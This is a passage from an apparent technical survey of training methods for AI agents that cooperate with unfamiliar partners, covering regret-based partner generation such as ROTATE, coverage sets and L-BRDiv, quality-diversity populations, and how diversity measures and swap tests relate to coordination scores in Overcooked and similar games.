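If the partner plays X, every choice the cooperator can make is optimal, so the regret is 0. If the partner plays Y, the regret equals the probability that the cooperator picks B. A partner trained to maximise regret therefore plays Y, although Y earns fewer points than X in both rows.

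### ROTATE: regret with a condition on competence

ROTATE treats training as a game between a partner generator, which looks for high regret, and a cooperator, which tries to reduce it. The generator may use only competent partners, meaning those that reach at least some score $K$ with their best response:

$$\min_{c}\ \max_{p\,:\,\max_a J(a,p)\,\ge\,K} R(c,p)$$

In practice, the program rewards a partner's competence instead of checking it, by adding $\lambda$ times the partner's best possible score to the regret. In the matrix game, X then beats Y for any $\lambda$ above 1/4, however the cooperator plays. Wang and colleagues also prove a general bound. If the best pair in a game scores 10 and the cooperator's worst possible score is 0, a partner that maximises this sum scores at least 5 with its best response when $\lambda=1$, and at least 8 when $\lambda=4$.

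The bonus does nothing about the handshake. The saboteur and the partner with the unfamiliar convention can both reach 10, so both receive $10\lambda$, and the saboteur keeps its lead of 2. ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from the middle of games as well as from the start. Let $R_s$ be the regret counted from situation $s$ onwards, and $V^*_s$ the most that any agent could still score with the partner from there. The partner maximises

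$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim X}\big[R_s+\lambda_1V^*_s\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S}\big[R_s+\lambda_2V^*_s\big]$$

where $X$ contains the situations that arise when the partner plays with the cooperator, and $S$ those that arise when it plays with its best response.

Suppose both weights are 1 and we score only situations halfway through, with 5 points still to win. After a failed handshake, nobody can score with the saboteur, so regret and competence are both 0. After a successful handshake, the saboteur plays normally. If the cooperator can take over and earn all 5 points, regret is 0 and competence is 5, so the saboteur's total across both situations is 5. With the unfamiliar convention, the cooperator might earn only 1 of the 5 points in either situation. Regret is then 4 and competence 5 in each, for a total of 18. Scoring partners this way closes the gap that the rationality condition of Lauffer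 and colleagues leaves after a failed handshake.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The program freezes the cooperator and trains a new partner and its best response from scratch. The partner maximises the objective above.
2. It adds the finished partner to a buffer that keeps all earlier ones.
3. It trains the cooperator with partners drawn uniformly from the buffer.

The buffer keeps the cooperator from forgetting old partners. Without it, scores with unseen partners fell in every game except the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen.

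### How well ROTATE cooperates

Wang and colleagues gave every method the same number of game steps and tested the cooperators with 9 to 13 unseen partners per game: self-play agents, BRDiv agents and scripted players. One rival method follows ROTATE's loop but trains each new partner to make the cooperator's score as low as possible. Another, PAIRED, comes from research on generating training environments and trains the cooperator, the partner and the partner's best response together, using plain regret. The table gives the percentage of food collected in Level-Based Foraging and the points scored in the five kitchens.

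| Method | Foraging | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROTATE | 89.5 | 175 | 252 | 83 | 116 | 107 |
| CoMeDi | 85.8 | 145 | 168 | 72 | 112 | 104 |
| COLE | 82.5 | 127 | 173 | 50 | 102 | 78 |
| Fictitious co-play | 77.9 | 129 | 182 | 72 | 78 | 83 |
| BRDiv | 77.2 | 100 | 175 | 45 | 67 | 87 |
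| PAIRED | 63.8 | 86 | 186 | 75 | 102 | 51 |
| Lowest-score partners | 19.0 | 108 | 259 | 65 | 78 | 36 |

Training with partners that were themselves trained to minimize the score works very badly in foraging and Forced Coordination, where no agent can score alone. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup without help, it is the best preparation because the agent learns to manage despite a hostile partner.

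ROTATE leads everywhere else, though only narrowly over CoMeDi in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. It also has the highest score with its least compatible test partner in five of the six games. Its lead mostly disappears with human proxies. ROTATE reached 0.84 of the proxy's self-play score in Cramped Room and 0.87 in Counter Circuit, while CoMeDi reached 0.86 and 0.89. ROTATE was more consistent across kitchens. Its lowest result was 0.61, while CoMeDi fell to 0.43 in Asymmetric Advantages and the cooperator trained with lowest-score partners fell to 0.25 in Forced Coordination.

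It is less clear how much the mid-game measurements contribute. Wang and colleagues built a five-round game in which two players earn a point for matching actions, and either can end the game at a loss by choosing a third action, sabotage. Partners trained on plain regret chose sabotage with near certainty in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never did. Rewarding competence only from the start of the game left an average sabotage probability of 0.21, even when that reward had a weight of 5. In the six larger games, however, this simpler reward improved on plain regret in most cases and narrowed the gap to ROTATE in four. Sabotage after a failed handshake may be less of a problem in those games than in one designed around it.

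A test for handshakes in Counter Circuit supports this. The team replaced some of the actions of each partner's best response with random ones. If the handshake were a single exact action, 10% random play would spoil it in about 8% of games, since one random action in six is right by luck. The average score should then drop by about 8%, but it fell only from 140.6 to 140.4. One or two saboteurs could go unnoticed in the average, but a population of them could not. The same population contained seven recognisable conventions, including passing onions over the counter, waiting to receive them, and doing everything alone.

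Another experiment separates the effect of the partners from the effect of the order in which they appear. A new cooperator, trained from scratch with ROTATE's finished population, did as well as the original in three games and worse in Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, the three kitchens where coordination is hardest. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the population itself, which a designer could also use in the ordinary two-stage recipe. Meeting the partners one by one helped in those three kitchens.

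The regret values are estimates and are sometimes poor. True regret can't be negative, because no agent scores more than the best response. But in Asymmetric Advantages the estimate was below zero from the eighth round of training onwards, probably in part because each new partner and its best response had too little time to learn. Training both from scratch in every round also takes a lot of computation.

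The competence condition allows some very strange partners. Suppose the saboteur in the landmark game reacts to a failed handshake by always moving one place clockwise from where its partner last stood. To an ordinary player, this looks like running away. But an agent that moves one place clockwise every round meets the saboteur every time, so the saboteur counts as fully competent, and its regret is high. Wang and colleagues would not call this sabotage, because in their view a competent partner with whom the cooperator scores badly has found a convention that the cooperator should learn. But regret, like a cross-play score, doesn't measure whether any stranger plays this way.

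### COLE and MACOP

Two methods from 2023 also choose what the cooperator practises based on its weaknesses. In *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start by observing that a rising average score can hide failures. During a maximum-entropy run, the average kept improving, but many agents came to score higher with older versions of the cooperator than with the newest one.

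Their method, COLE, makes this visible with a graph. Every agent is a node, and the connection from one to another carries the score they reach together. Each agent then keeps only the arrow to its best partner other than itself. An agent that attracts many arrows is a good cooperator, and ideally every new version would attract all of them. One generation of training works as follows:

1. The program lets all agents in the population play with one another and fills in the scores.
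2. It works out which agents cooperate badly with the rest. For this it uses the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a team's earnings, which averages what a member adds over every order in which the team could assemble.
3. It trains a new version of the cooperator, partly with its own copy and partly with partners from the population. Agents that cooperate badly come up more often, and so do agents that have rarely had a turn.
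4. The new version joins the population.

Li and colleagues prove that the sequence converges to an agent that all others prefer, provided that every new version ranks high enough among the preferred partners. That condition assumes much of what a designer would want to prove. Unlike regret, the weighting doesn't account for whether a better score with a difficult partner is possible. This omission does less harm in COLE than in a search for hostile partners, because COLE's agents all learn to score and none is rewarded for sabotage.

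With a human proxy, COLE scored higher than self-play, fictitious co-play, maximum entropy and an older population method in all five kitchens. With the rival methods' trained agents as partners, it had no lead in Asymmetric Advantages and its largest lead in Counter Circuit, where it scored 106 points against 77. Self-play during training helped COLE work with these expert partners. In Cramped Room, a version that spent a quarter of its training in self-play averaged 213 points with them, while one trained only with difficult partners averaged 170. In the later comparison by Wang and colleagues, COLE scored lower than fictitious co-play in four of six games, though only slightly lower in Cramped Room.

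COLE's partners are by-products of training the cooperator, whereas MACOP, the method in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, trains a group of partners specifically to score well with suitable teammates and badly with the current cooperator. A Jensen-Shannon term keeps the group varied. The cooperator then learns to play with these partners, and the cycle repeats until MACOP finds no more incompatible ones.

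Without the variety term, a MACOP partner maximises its best possible score minus $\alpha$ times its score with the cooperator. This can be rewritten in terms of regret:

$$\max_a J(a,p)-\alpha J(c,p)=\alpha R(c,p)+(1-\alpha)\max_a J(a,p)$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is plain regret, and at lower values it is regret plus a bonus for competence from the start of the game. MACOP therefore does not rule out handshakes, and neither would ROTATE without its mid-game measurements.

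The two methods also guard against forgetting differently. MACOP's cooperator never trains with earlier partners again. Instead, its network has a shared trunk and several output branches. A penalty keeps the trunk close to its earlier states. Each new partner gets a new branch, but MACOP discards it if an existing branch does nearly as well. In eight scenarios from four games, including foraging and StarCraft, MACOP scored nearly 20% higher on average than the methods it was compared with. Training stops when MACOP fails to find another incompatible partner, but that may only mean that the search was not good enough.

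### Partners mixed from the cooperator and chance

Designers can also train a cooperator without training its partners separately. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) build each partner from the current cooperator. The partner acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise does what the cooperator would do. The program draws a new $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each partner. Some partners' random actions are also biased, for example toward stepping left.

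The cooperator plays ten trial games with every candidate, and the program keeps the candidates whose scores vary most as training partners. This variance, called the learnability score, is zero if the cooperator always fails or always succeeds with a partner, and highest if half the games earn nothing and half earn the maximum. Calculating it doesn't require a best response, so it takes much less compute than regret.

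But variance may not reflect regret at all. If the cooperator scores exactly 2 out of 10 in every game with the unfamiliar convention, the variance is 0 and the program drops a partner with a regret of 8. Now suppose a partner tosses a coin before each game to decide whether to cooperate perfectly or stand still. The scores of 10 and 0 give a variance of 25, the highest possible, even if the cooperator already plays as well as anyone could. The method suits partners with whom the cooperator sometimes succeeds, but it cannot start training on a convention with which the cooperator never succeeds.

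The resulting cooperator scored an average of 94.4 points with unseen partners across the five standard kitchens. Maximum entropy and fictitious co-play, with 48 partners each, scored 67.8 and 45.2. An earlier method that mixes in a fixed share of random actions scored 76.8. The selection step added little, since a version that drew its mixed partners without selection scored 90.0. Most of that difference came from Asymmetric Advantages, and there was none in Counter Circuit. The test partners included random and motionless ones, and practicing with half-random partners is an obvious way to prepare for those.

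Twelve people then played in three kitchens with this cooperator and with three others, trained respectively by self-play, maximum entropy and the fixed mixture. They scored significantly higher with the new cooperator and found it more adaptive and less frustrating. The 2026 conference version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* adds tests in Level-Based Foraging. Ruhdorfer and colleagues acknowledge that their generator mainly varies skill and simple habits, and suggest adding partners with different goals.

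### Planning for the worst partner or the average one

Regret can reach zero only if one policy is a best response to every partner, and often no such policy exists. Wang and colleagues describe a game in which two agents simultaneously grab one of two objects and earn a point only if they choose different ones. One partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. A cooperator that takes the second object with probability $q$ scores an average of $q$ with the first partner and $1-q$ with the second. A best response to either partner scores 1, so the cooperator's regrets are $1-q$ and $q$, and the larger is at least 1/2.

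Suppose nine strangers in ten take the first object. Training for the average score gives an agent that always takes the second, which averages 0.9 points but fails with one stranger in ten. Training for the smallest worst-case regret gives an agent that tosses a coin and averages 0.5 with everyone, so it gives up a lot of its average score to protect a tenth of its partners. If the game lasts ten rounds and both agents can see what happened, the loss is small relative to the total score. An agent that opens with a coin toss and then adapts averages 9.5 with everyone, while one that opens with the second object and then adapts averages 9.9. The two training aims differ most when an early mistake loses many points or can't be corrected.

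Unavoidable regret also affects how a designer should sample partners. A program that always picks the partner with the highest regret could return to these two forever, even though the cooperator has nothing left to learn from them. To avoid this, ROTATE draws uniformly from its buffer.

Villin and colleagues compared three aims on fixed lists of partners: the highest average score, the highest worst-case score and the smallest worst-case regret. For the last two, the program keeps shifting weight towards the partners that currently look worst by the chosen measure. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma with nine known partners, where they could compute everything exactly, the agent trained for each aim did best on that aim's measure. The agent trained for the worst-case score had faced only a partner that always defects, so it had not learned how to respond to one that cooperates. Its largest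 regret was 9 points, the same amount that each of two copies loses when both defect throughout and earn 3 points instead of 12.

They then trained cooperators in two Overcooked-style kitchens, with partners that varied in how much they cared about others' rewards and about losses. With unseen partners of the same kind, the results were:

| Aim in training | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
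| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 151 | 34 | 327 |
| Worst-case score | 196 | 66 | 266 |
| Worst-case regret | 172 | 65 | 248 |

Surprisingly, training for either worst-case objective also produced higher average scores. This was also true with the training partners, where the agent trained for the worst-case score averaged 267 points and the agent trained for the average score only 210. The best response to a mix of partners has, by definition, the highest possible average on that mix, so the agent trained for the average had not reached it within 40 million steps. At least part of the advantage of worst-case training therefore comes from learning faster from difficult partners.

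Worst-case scores succeeded here but failed in foraging, where the cooperator collected only 19% of the food, because the two studies got their partners differently. Villin and colleagues chose partners from a list of agents that had all learned to cook, and assumed that the cooperator's behaviour always makes some difference to the score. In ROTATE's comparison, the program could train new partners to be as unhelpful as possible.

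Each aim thus rests on a guess about which partners the cooperator will meet. Training for the average score assumes that it will meet each kind of partner about as often as it did in training. Training for the worst-case score assumes that it may meet any partner on the list and that a very low score is unacceptable whatever the cause, which Villin and colleagues consider sensible in surgery, for example. Training for worst-case regret also allows for any partner, but it doesn't penalize low scores that no cooperator could have improved. ROTATE mixes these assumptions. Its generator treats every competent partner as possible, and its buffer then treats the partners found so far as equally likely. If one of thirty partners in the buffer plays the way most people do, the cooperator spends a thirtieth of its practice with that partner.

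## Which differences between partners matter

If the best way to play with two partners is the same, a cooperator that has practised with one has little to learn from the other. Two partners therefore differ in a way that matters if no single response is best for both. Rahman and colleagues built a definition on this idea in their work on minimum coverage sets. A set of responses $R$ is a coverage set if it contains a best response to every possible partner:

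$$\max_{r\in R}J(r,p)=\max_a J(a,p)\quad\text{for every partner }p$$

A minimum coverage set contains a best response to every partner, and removing any response would leave some partner without one. A training population needs only one partner for each response in the set.

### Three partners and two responses

Take a version of the landmark game in which only the tenth round earns a point and neither player sees where the other goes. There are three possible partners:

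| Partner | Rounds 1 to 9 | Round 10 | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | North | North | End at north |
| B | East | North | End at north |
| C | North five times, east four times | East | End at east |

The minimum coverage set has two members, one that ends at north and one that ends at east. A designer with room for two partners should keep C and either A or B. But a designer who chose the pair that acts differently in the most rounds would keep A and B, which differ in 9 rounds, while B and C differ in 6 and A and C in 5. A cooperator trained with A and B always ends at north and never scores with C. The divergence over whole episodes is $\ln 2$ for every pair, so it doesn't help the designer choose either.

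Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in Cooperative Reaching, where players score by meeting in a corner. They found that one of the rival methods produced partners that differed only superficially and left some of the rewarding corners unvisited.

If the players can see each other, a single policy can watch its partner for nine rounds and then end at the right landmark with any of the three partners, so the minimum coverage set shrinks to one response. But the cooperator still has to learn which behaviour goes with which ending. If it has trained only with A and C, it may see B go east nine times, mistake it for C, and end at east. Training with B would prevent this mistake, even though B doesn't require a separate response. The coverage argument omits this problem because it rests on the assumption that the cooperator can identify its partner accurately.

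A minimum coverage set can also be very large. In the ordinary landmark game, a partner could follow any of the $4^{10}$ possible sequences of landmarks, whatever the other player does. An agent scores 10 with such a partner only by following the same sequence, so no policy is a best response to two of them, and the set has over a million members. Hardly any of these partners resemble anyone the cooperator will meet. Rahman and colleagues' method searches for only $K$ members of the set, where $K$ is a number the designer chooses.

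### Conventions that incompatibility leaves out

LIPO and BRDiv train partners to score badly with one another's teammates. This objective finds the best responses to different conventions if those responses fail completely with each other's partners. But it may reject a convention whose best response also does fairly well with other partners, because including that convention raises the population's cross-play scores.

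Rahman and colleagues show this in a small repeated game. Both players choose A, B or C at the same time. If both choose A, they get 10 points, and if both choose B or both choose C, they get 6. A with B is worth nothing, and the pairings of C with A or B are worth 4 on average. C is the best response to a partner that always plays C, so the minimum coverage set has three members. BRDiv's objective for three partners is five times the sum of their self-play scores minus twice the sum of their cross-play scores:

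| Population | Self-play total | Cross-play total | BRDiv's objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | 22 | 16 | 78 |
| A, B and a second B | 22 | 12 | 86 |

The second B duplicates only one member, with a cross-play score of 6 in each direction. C is compatible with both other members, so it adds four smaller scores that sum to more. Changing the weight on cross-play doesn't help, because the two populations have equal self-play totals and the one with the duplicate has the lower cross-play total.

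Weighted Cooperative Reaching gives a larger example. Two players each walk to one of four corners and receive these rewards:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A population with one partner per corner has a self-play total of 36 and a cross-play total of 48. If two partners go to corner A and two to corner B, both totals are 40. The second population has higher self-play and lower cross-play, so it scores higher under BRDiv at any weight.

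Rahman and colleagues reach the same conclusion about LIPO, but their formula for LIPO subtracts the sum of all cross-play scores. Charakorn and colleagues' original definition subtracts only each agent's highest cross-play score. Under that definition, the four corners score $36-24\lambda$ and the duplicated population scores $40-40\lambda$, so the four corners score higher whenever the weight $\lambda$ is above 1/4. The proof therefore holds for BRDiv but not for LIPO as originally defined.

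BRDiv leaves out corners C and D, which a cooperator loses least by missing. If a stranger heads for C, an agent that goes to A still earns 6 of a possible 8 points. This loss matters only if many strangers use C or D.

### L-BRDiv

To avoid rejecting such conventions, Rahman and colleagues replaced the penalty on cross-play with a condition. Their method, L-BRDiv, trains $K$ partners and $K$ responses together. As in BRDiv, $C_{ij}$ is the return when partner $i$ plays with the best response to partner $j$. Training solves

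$$\max\sum_i C_{ii}\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_{ij}+\tau\le C_{ii}\ \text{ and }\ C_{ji}+\tau\le C_{ii}\quad\text{for all } i\neq j$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive margin. Each partner has to score better with its own response than with any other, and each response has to score better with its own partner than with any other.

With $\tau=0.5$, the setting used in Weighted Cooperative Reaching, the partner that goes to C passes because it scores 8 with its own response and at most 6 with any other. A second partner that goes to A fails because it scores 10 both with its own response and with the first A partner's, which leaves no gap. Once the gap exceeds the margin $\tau$, lowering cross-play scores further has no benefit.

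The program can't impose such conditions on a neural network directly, so it gives each condition its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight grows while the partners violate the condition and shrinks towards zero once they satisfy it. With four partners, there are 24 weights. If every weight stayed at 1, the objective would equal BRDiv's apart from a constant.

Rahman and colleagues compared L-BRDiv with LIPO and BRDiv in four games, using four random seeds. In the repeated matrix game, L-BRDiv consistently found all three responses, while the other methods found two. It was the only method to find all four corners in Weighted Cooperative Reaching. In Level-Based Foraging, it found five of the six possible orders with three seeds and four orders with the remaining seed, more than the other methods found. In these three games, cooperators trained with L-BRDiv's partners scored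 significantly higher with unseen scripted partners. In ordinary Cooperative Reaching, where the wrong corner earns nothing, all three methods found every corner and BRDiv scored slightly higher.

The comparison favored the older methods in one respect, because the team tuned those methods' cross-play weights by checking which values found the most members of the minimum coverage set. A designer can't do this in an unfamiliar game. The chosen weight for LIPO ranged from 0.08 in one game to 8 in another. L-BRDiv learns these weights, but its designers still had to choose the margin and the number of partners, $K$. They set $K$ to 3, 4, 4 and 6, the number of conventions in each game.

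The test partners also suited the theory. In foraging, for example, six of the eight followed one of the six orders. The cooperators could not see what their partners did. They played several episodes with each partner and used the scores to work out which response to give. The experiments therefore tested adaptation over repeated games, which is easier than cooperating from the first episode.

Hiding the partner's actions also ruled out sabotage. In a game where players can see each other, a partner could copy A, add a handshake and refuse to cooperate without it. It would satisfy both conditions and score nearly 10 in self-play, so L-BRDiv would select it over an honest partner that goes to C and scores 8. Rahman and colleagues argue that a general method should not exclude saboteurs, since a real teammate might behave that way, but they also suggest adding a technique to discourage sabotage.

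L-BRDiv can also exclude weak partners. Suppose a clumsy partner can score at most 4, and only with a patient teammate who would score 5 with an expert. The patient teammate is the clumsy partner's only best response, so it belongs in the minimum coverage set. But it scores higher with the expert than with the clumsy partner, which violates the second condition.

### Filling a map of behaviours

A designer can also list the ways partners might behave and try to cover every combination, instead of looking for different responses. Quality-diversity search does this by looking for solutions that are both good and different from one another in ways the designer chose in advance. A common version, MAP-Elites, divides the range of behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution it finds for each.

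In 2019, Canaan and colleagues used MAP-Elites to produce partners for testing other Hanabi agents. They sorted agents by how often an agent gave a hint when it could, and by how likely its cards were to be playable when it played them, judging only by what the hints literally stated. They divided each trait into 20 intervals, which made a grid of 400 cells. Each agent was an ordered list of 15 rules chosen from 135, and the search created new agents by changing and recombining these lists. After the search had created a million agents, 326 cells held an agent that scored any points. The best agent scored 20.51 out of 25 when paired with a copy of itself.

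The team then ran the search again and compared agents from the same cell in different runs. Given the same situation, two such agents chose the same action 58% of the time, out of 13 possible actions on average. Yet they scored 8.07 points together, almost the same as the 8.10 they averaged with their own copies. A score of 8 is low for Hanabi, however, and stronger players with more elaborate codes would probably lose more points by disagreeing this often.

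Canaan and colleagues also paired every agent in the first run with every other and recorded each agent's best partner. Only 51 of the 326 agents were anyone's best partner, and ten of those were the best partners for nearly two thirds of the population. This gives a rough idea of how few responses a varied population can need. The 51 agents aren't a true coverage set, since a better response may exist outside the pool. With 400 games per pair, chance also decides many close comparisons.

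One group of best partners scored poorly with copies of themselves. They rarely gave hints, and each of the ten agents they suited tended to play cards that it knew were unplayable. Without hints, those agents couldn't tell which cards were unplayable. Rarely giving hints is a distinct response and belongs in the coverage set, but only because the set includes partners that play against their own team.

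### A wider range of subtasks and a lower score

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested whether such a map produces good training partners in Overcooked. They varied three counts: how often agents picked up onions, how often they picked up dishes, and how many ingredients they put in the pot. They divided each count into ten intervals, which made 1,000 cells, and tried 25,000 pairs of agents.

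They trained cooperators with this population and with four others, each of 36 agents, taken from *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for comparing cooperation methods. All the cooperators then played with unseen partners in six kitchens. The researchers measured the variety of each population in three ways:

- Skill variance is the variance of the average scores that its teams reach.
- Event dispersion is based on how often each agent completes each subtask. If every agent is a point whose coordinates are these counts, the measure is the logarithm of the volume over which the points spread.
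- Joint dispersion is the same measure with the score as an extra coordinate.

The swap loss in the fourth column is the number of points a pair loses when the partner changes halfway through the game. It describes the cooperator rather than the population.

| Training population | Skill variance | Event dispersion | Joint dispersion | Swap loss | Score with unseen partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
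| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 14.3 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 0.51 |
| Maximum entropy | 17.0 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 0.47 |
| Trajectory Diversity | 16.2 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious co-play | 16.4 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 0.38 |
| Quality diversity | 4.8 | 10.3 | 10.7 | −8.6 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity population covered the widest range of subtasks and produced the worst cooperator. Hedayatian and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the populations' ranking on each measure with their ranking by score. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.3 for skill variance, −0.4 for both dispersion measures and 0.7 for the swap loss. They conclude that a population's diversity poorly predicts how well it trains a cooperator, and that it matters more whether the cooperator learns to model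 its partners.

### What a swapped partner reveals

The swap test pairs the cooperator with one training partner for the first half of an episode and another for the second. If $J_{ii}$ is the return when partner $i$ stays for the whole episode and $J_{ij}$ the return when partner $j$ takes over, the loss is

$$\Delta_{ij}=J_{ii}-J_{ij}$$

averaged over all pairs. The idea is that a cooperator that has formed expectations about partner $i$ will play badly with $j$ because those expectations no longer fit. A cooperator that treats all partners alike should be unaffected.

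The landmark game shows a problem with this reasoning. Suppose each partner always goes to one landmark, and after round five a partner with a different landmark takes over. Three cooperators would score as follows on average:

| Cooperator | Same partner throughout | Partner swapped after round five | Swap loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always goes north | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Guesses once, then always goes where its partner was in round one | 9.25 | 4.25 | 5 |
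| Guesses once, then goes where its partner was in the previous round | 9.25 | 8.25 | 1 |

The test correctly identifies the agent that ignores its partner, but it gives the highest value to an agent that decides in round one and never revises that decision. The follower, which adapts best, loses only one point. A small loss can mean either that a cooperator has no model of its partner or that it updates its model quickly.

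After the swap, the new partner also has to continue in a kitchen that another partner has been using. Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar states alone can make agents fail, so part of the loss may come from the partner. The loss is also measured in points, so a cooperator that scores well has more to lose, and this alone could produce some correlation between loss and success. The quality-diversity cooperator's loss was negative, whereas ignoring its partners would give a loss near zero, so the swaps must have helped, perhaps by freeing pairs that had got stuck.

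*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) examined the cooperator's memory more directly. The partners in its Overcooked experiments differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the cooperator could decide which job its partner did. After training, the researchers fitted simple linear models, called probes, to predict the partner's two speeds from the numbers in the cooperator's memory. The predictions were no better than chance at the start of an episode and improved as it went on. They were most accurate for a cooperator trained with varied partners. That cooperator also scored higher than one trained with a single partner and one without a memory.

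Another cooperator trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign their jobs, and the probes were much less accurate for it. The differences in speed mattered more to the cooperator that could act on them by assigning jobs. This fits the idea behind coverage sets, that a difference between partners matters when it changes the best response.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also designed a swap test that avoids one of the problems above. In half the training episodes, the partner changes at a random moment, so the cooperator benefits from keeping its model of the partner up to date. In the test, the new partner has the opposite strengths to the old one, so the old division of work is wrong.

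Hedayatian and colleagues suggest making partner modelling an explicit aim of training. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar by also training their cooperator to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends on what the partner is about to do. Cross-play scores clearly fell when they removed this task. But the task also requires predicting how the kitchen itself changes, so the gain may not come entirely from modelling the partner better.

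### How much five populations can show

Hedayatian and colleagues calculated their correlations from five populations in one game. If the swap loss were unrelated to success, a rank correlation of 0.7 or more would still occur by chance about 12% of the time (in 14 of the 120 possible orders).

The results also depend heavily on the quality-diversity population. Without it, the correlation changes from −0.4 to 0.2 for both dispersion measures, from 0.3 to −0.4 for skill variance, and from 0.7 to 0.4 for the swap loss. Among the other four populations, Hidden-Utility Self-Play had both the highest dispersion and the best cooperator. So the study doesn't show that a wider range of subtasks does harm. With PopGen's written partners, Teiletche and colleagues found that more semantic variety helped, at least up to four behaviours.

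The quality-diversity population may also have failed because its agents varied too little in skill. Its skill variance was 4.8, compared with at least 14.3 for the other populations, which included agents from different stages of training. Fictitious co-play also did much worse without its weaker partners. Adding weaker versions of the same agents to the quality-diversity population and training another cooperator with it would help separate the two explanations.

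The agents may also have been alike in ways that the three counts did not measure. All of them started from the same pre-trained network, and the search changed only its last layer, so agents that picked up very different numbers of onions could still share habits, such as which way to walk round a counter.

The test partners may also have favoured Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which produced the highest-scoring cooperator. They had learned from randomly weighted rewards for events, as had the partners that cooperator trained with.

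### What a useful measure would need

A measure would first have to distinguish partners that differ from one another from partners that are merely unpredictable. *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, by Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, does this with two numbers, calculated from the recipes that each pair completed in a multi-recipe version of Overcooked. Diversity is the entropy of the recipes completed by the whole population. Specialisation is minus the average entropy of the individual pairs, so it is highest when every pair sticks to one recipe. The sum of the two numbers is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, applied to completed recipes instead of actions.

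In one set of experiments, training with unspecialised partners produced less robust cooperators. So did training with "overfit" partners, which often failed even with an agent that could cooperate widely. Minimising cross-play scores produced partners that were diverse and specialised but overfit. Mixed-play reduced the overfitting but risked making the partners less specialised. Measuring overfitting, however, requires an agent that already cooperates with many partners, which is what the designer is trying to train.

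The measure should also reflect how much a difference costs. A minimum coverage set treats every distinct response as equally necessary, even if the second-best one scores almost as well. One alternative is to ask how many points a cooperator loses because it has to serve two partners, $p$ and $q$, with one policy:

$$d(p,q)=\max_a J(a,p)+\max_b J(b,q)-\max_c\big[J(c,p)+J(c,q)\big]$$

For a north-goer and an east-goer in the ordinary landmark game, this quantity is 10 + 10 − 19 = 1, because one policy can open at north and then follow its partner. If the players can't see each other, it is 10 + 10 − 10 = 10. The partners behave identically in both cases, so any measure based only on their behaviour would give the same value for both games. But calculating this quantity takes a lot of computation. For 36 partners, a designer would have to train 36 specialists and 630 policies that each serve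 a pair. Choosing the best responses from an existing pool, as Canaan and colleagues did, would take less computation but be less exact.

This measure still doesn't account for how common a partner is. The north-goer and a saboteur that demands a handshake at east have a difference of 1, the same as two ordinary partners. Villin and colleagues point out that a designer needs both a varied pool and a probability for each kind of partner, and that researchers often neglect the probabilities.

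To help a designer choose partners, a measure must also be available before the cooperator is trained. The swap loss isn't, and Hedayatian and colleagues list a version that doesn't depend on the cooperator as future work. Any replacement will need testing on many more than five populations. The evaluation of BRDiv came closer to such a test because it compared the objective with cooperators' scores across individual populations.

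## How results depend on the populations used for training and testing

A cooperative agent's score depends on how many partners it trained with, what kind they were, and which partners it is tested with. All three often differ between published comparisons, so a method can rank first in one paper and near the bottom in another.

### How many partners

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), McKee, Leibo and colleagues trained groups of one, two, four and eight agents in four games, and groups of 16 in one of those games. Agents in each group played with one another and all kept learning, so this was population play rather than the two-stage method with frozen partners. The researchers then mixed agents from separately trained groups and recorded how well they did.

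They also measured how differently the members of a group behaved. Their measure, expected action variation, compares two agents in the same situation $s$ by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_1(a\mid s)-\pi_2(a\mid s)\big|$$

and averages the result over pairs of agents and over situations from their games. If one agent goes left with probability 0.9 and right otherwise, and another goes left with probability 0.4, the value is 0.5. For agents that never act at random, it is the probability that two of them choose different actions. Like the other statistical measures, it ignores the score.

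Larger groups had more action variation in all four games. Part of that rise is automatic, because a single agent can't differ from itself. Rewards rose in only two of the games:

| Game | Players | Effect of larger groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overcooked | Two, with a shared reward | Higher scores (p = 0.008) |
| Capture the Flag | Two teams of two | Stronger teams |
| HarvestPatch | Six, who each profit from picking apples but together can exhaust the supply | None found |
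| Traffic Navigation | Eight, who each have their own destination and lose points in collisions | None found |

In Capture the Flag, McKee and colleagues rated the groups on the Elo scale used in chess, where a difference in rating corresponds to an expected share of wins. Groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents scored 751, 936, 1042, 1123 and 1145, respectively. Agents from a group of 2 should therefore win about 74% of games against an agent trained alone, but agents from a group of 16 should win only about 53% against agents from a group of 8. In Overcooked, the largest gain also came from increasing the group from one agent to two.

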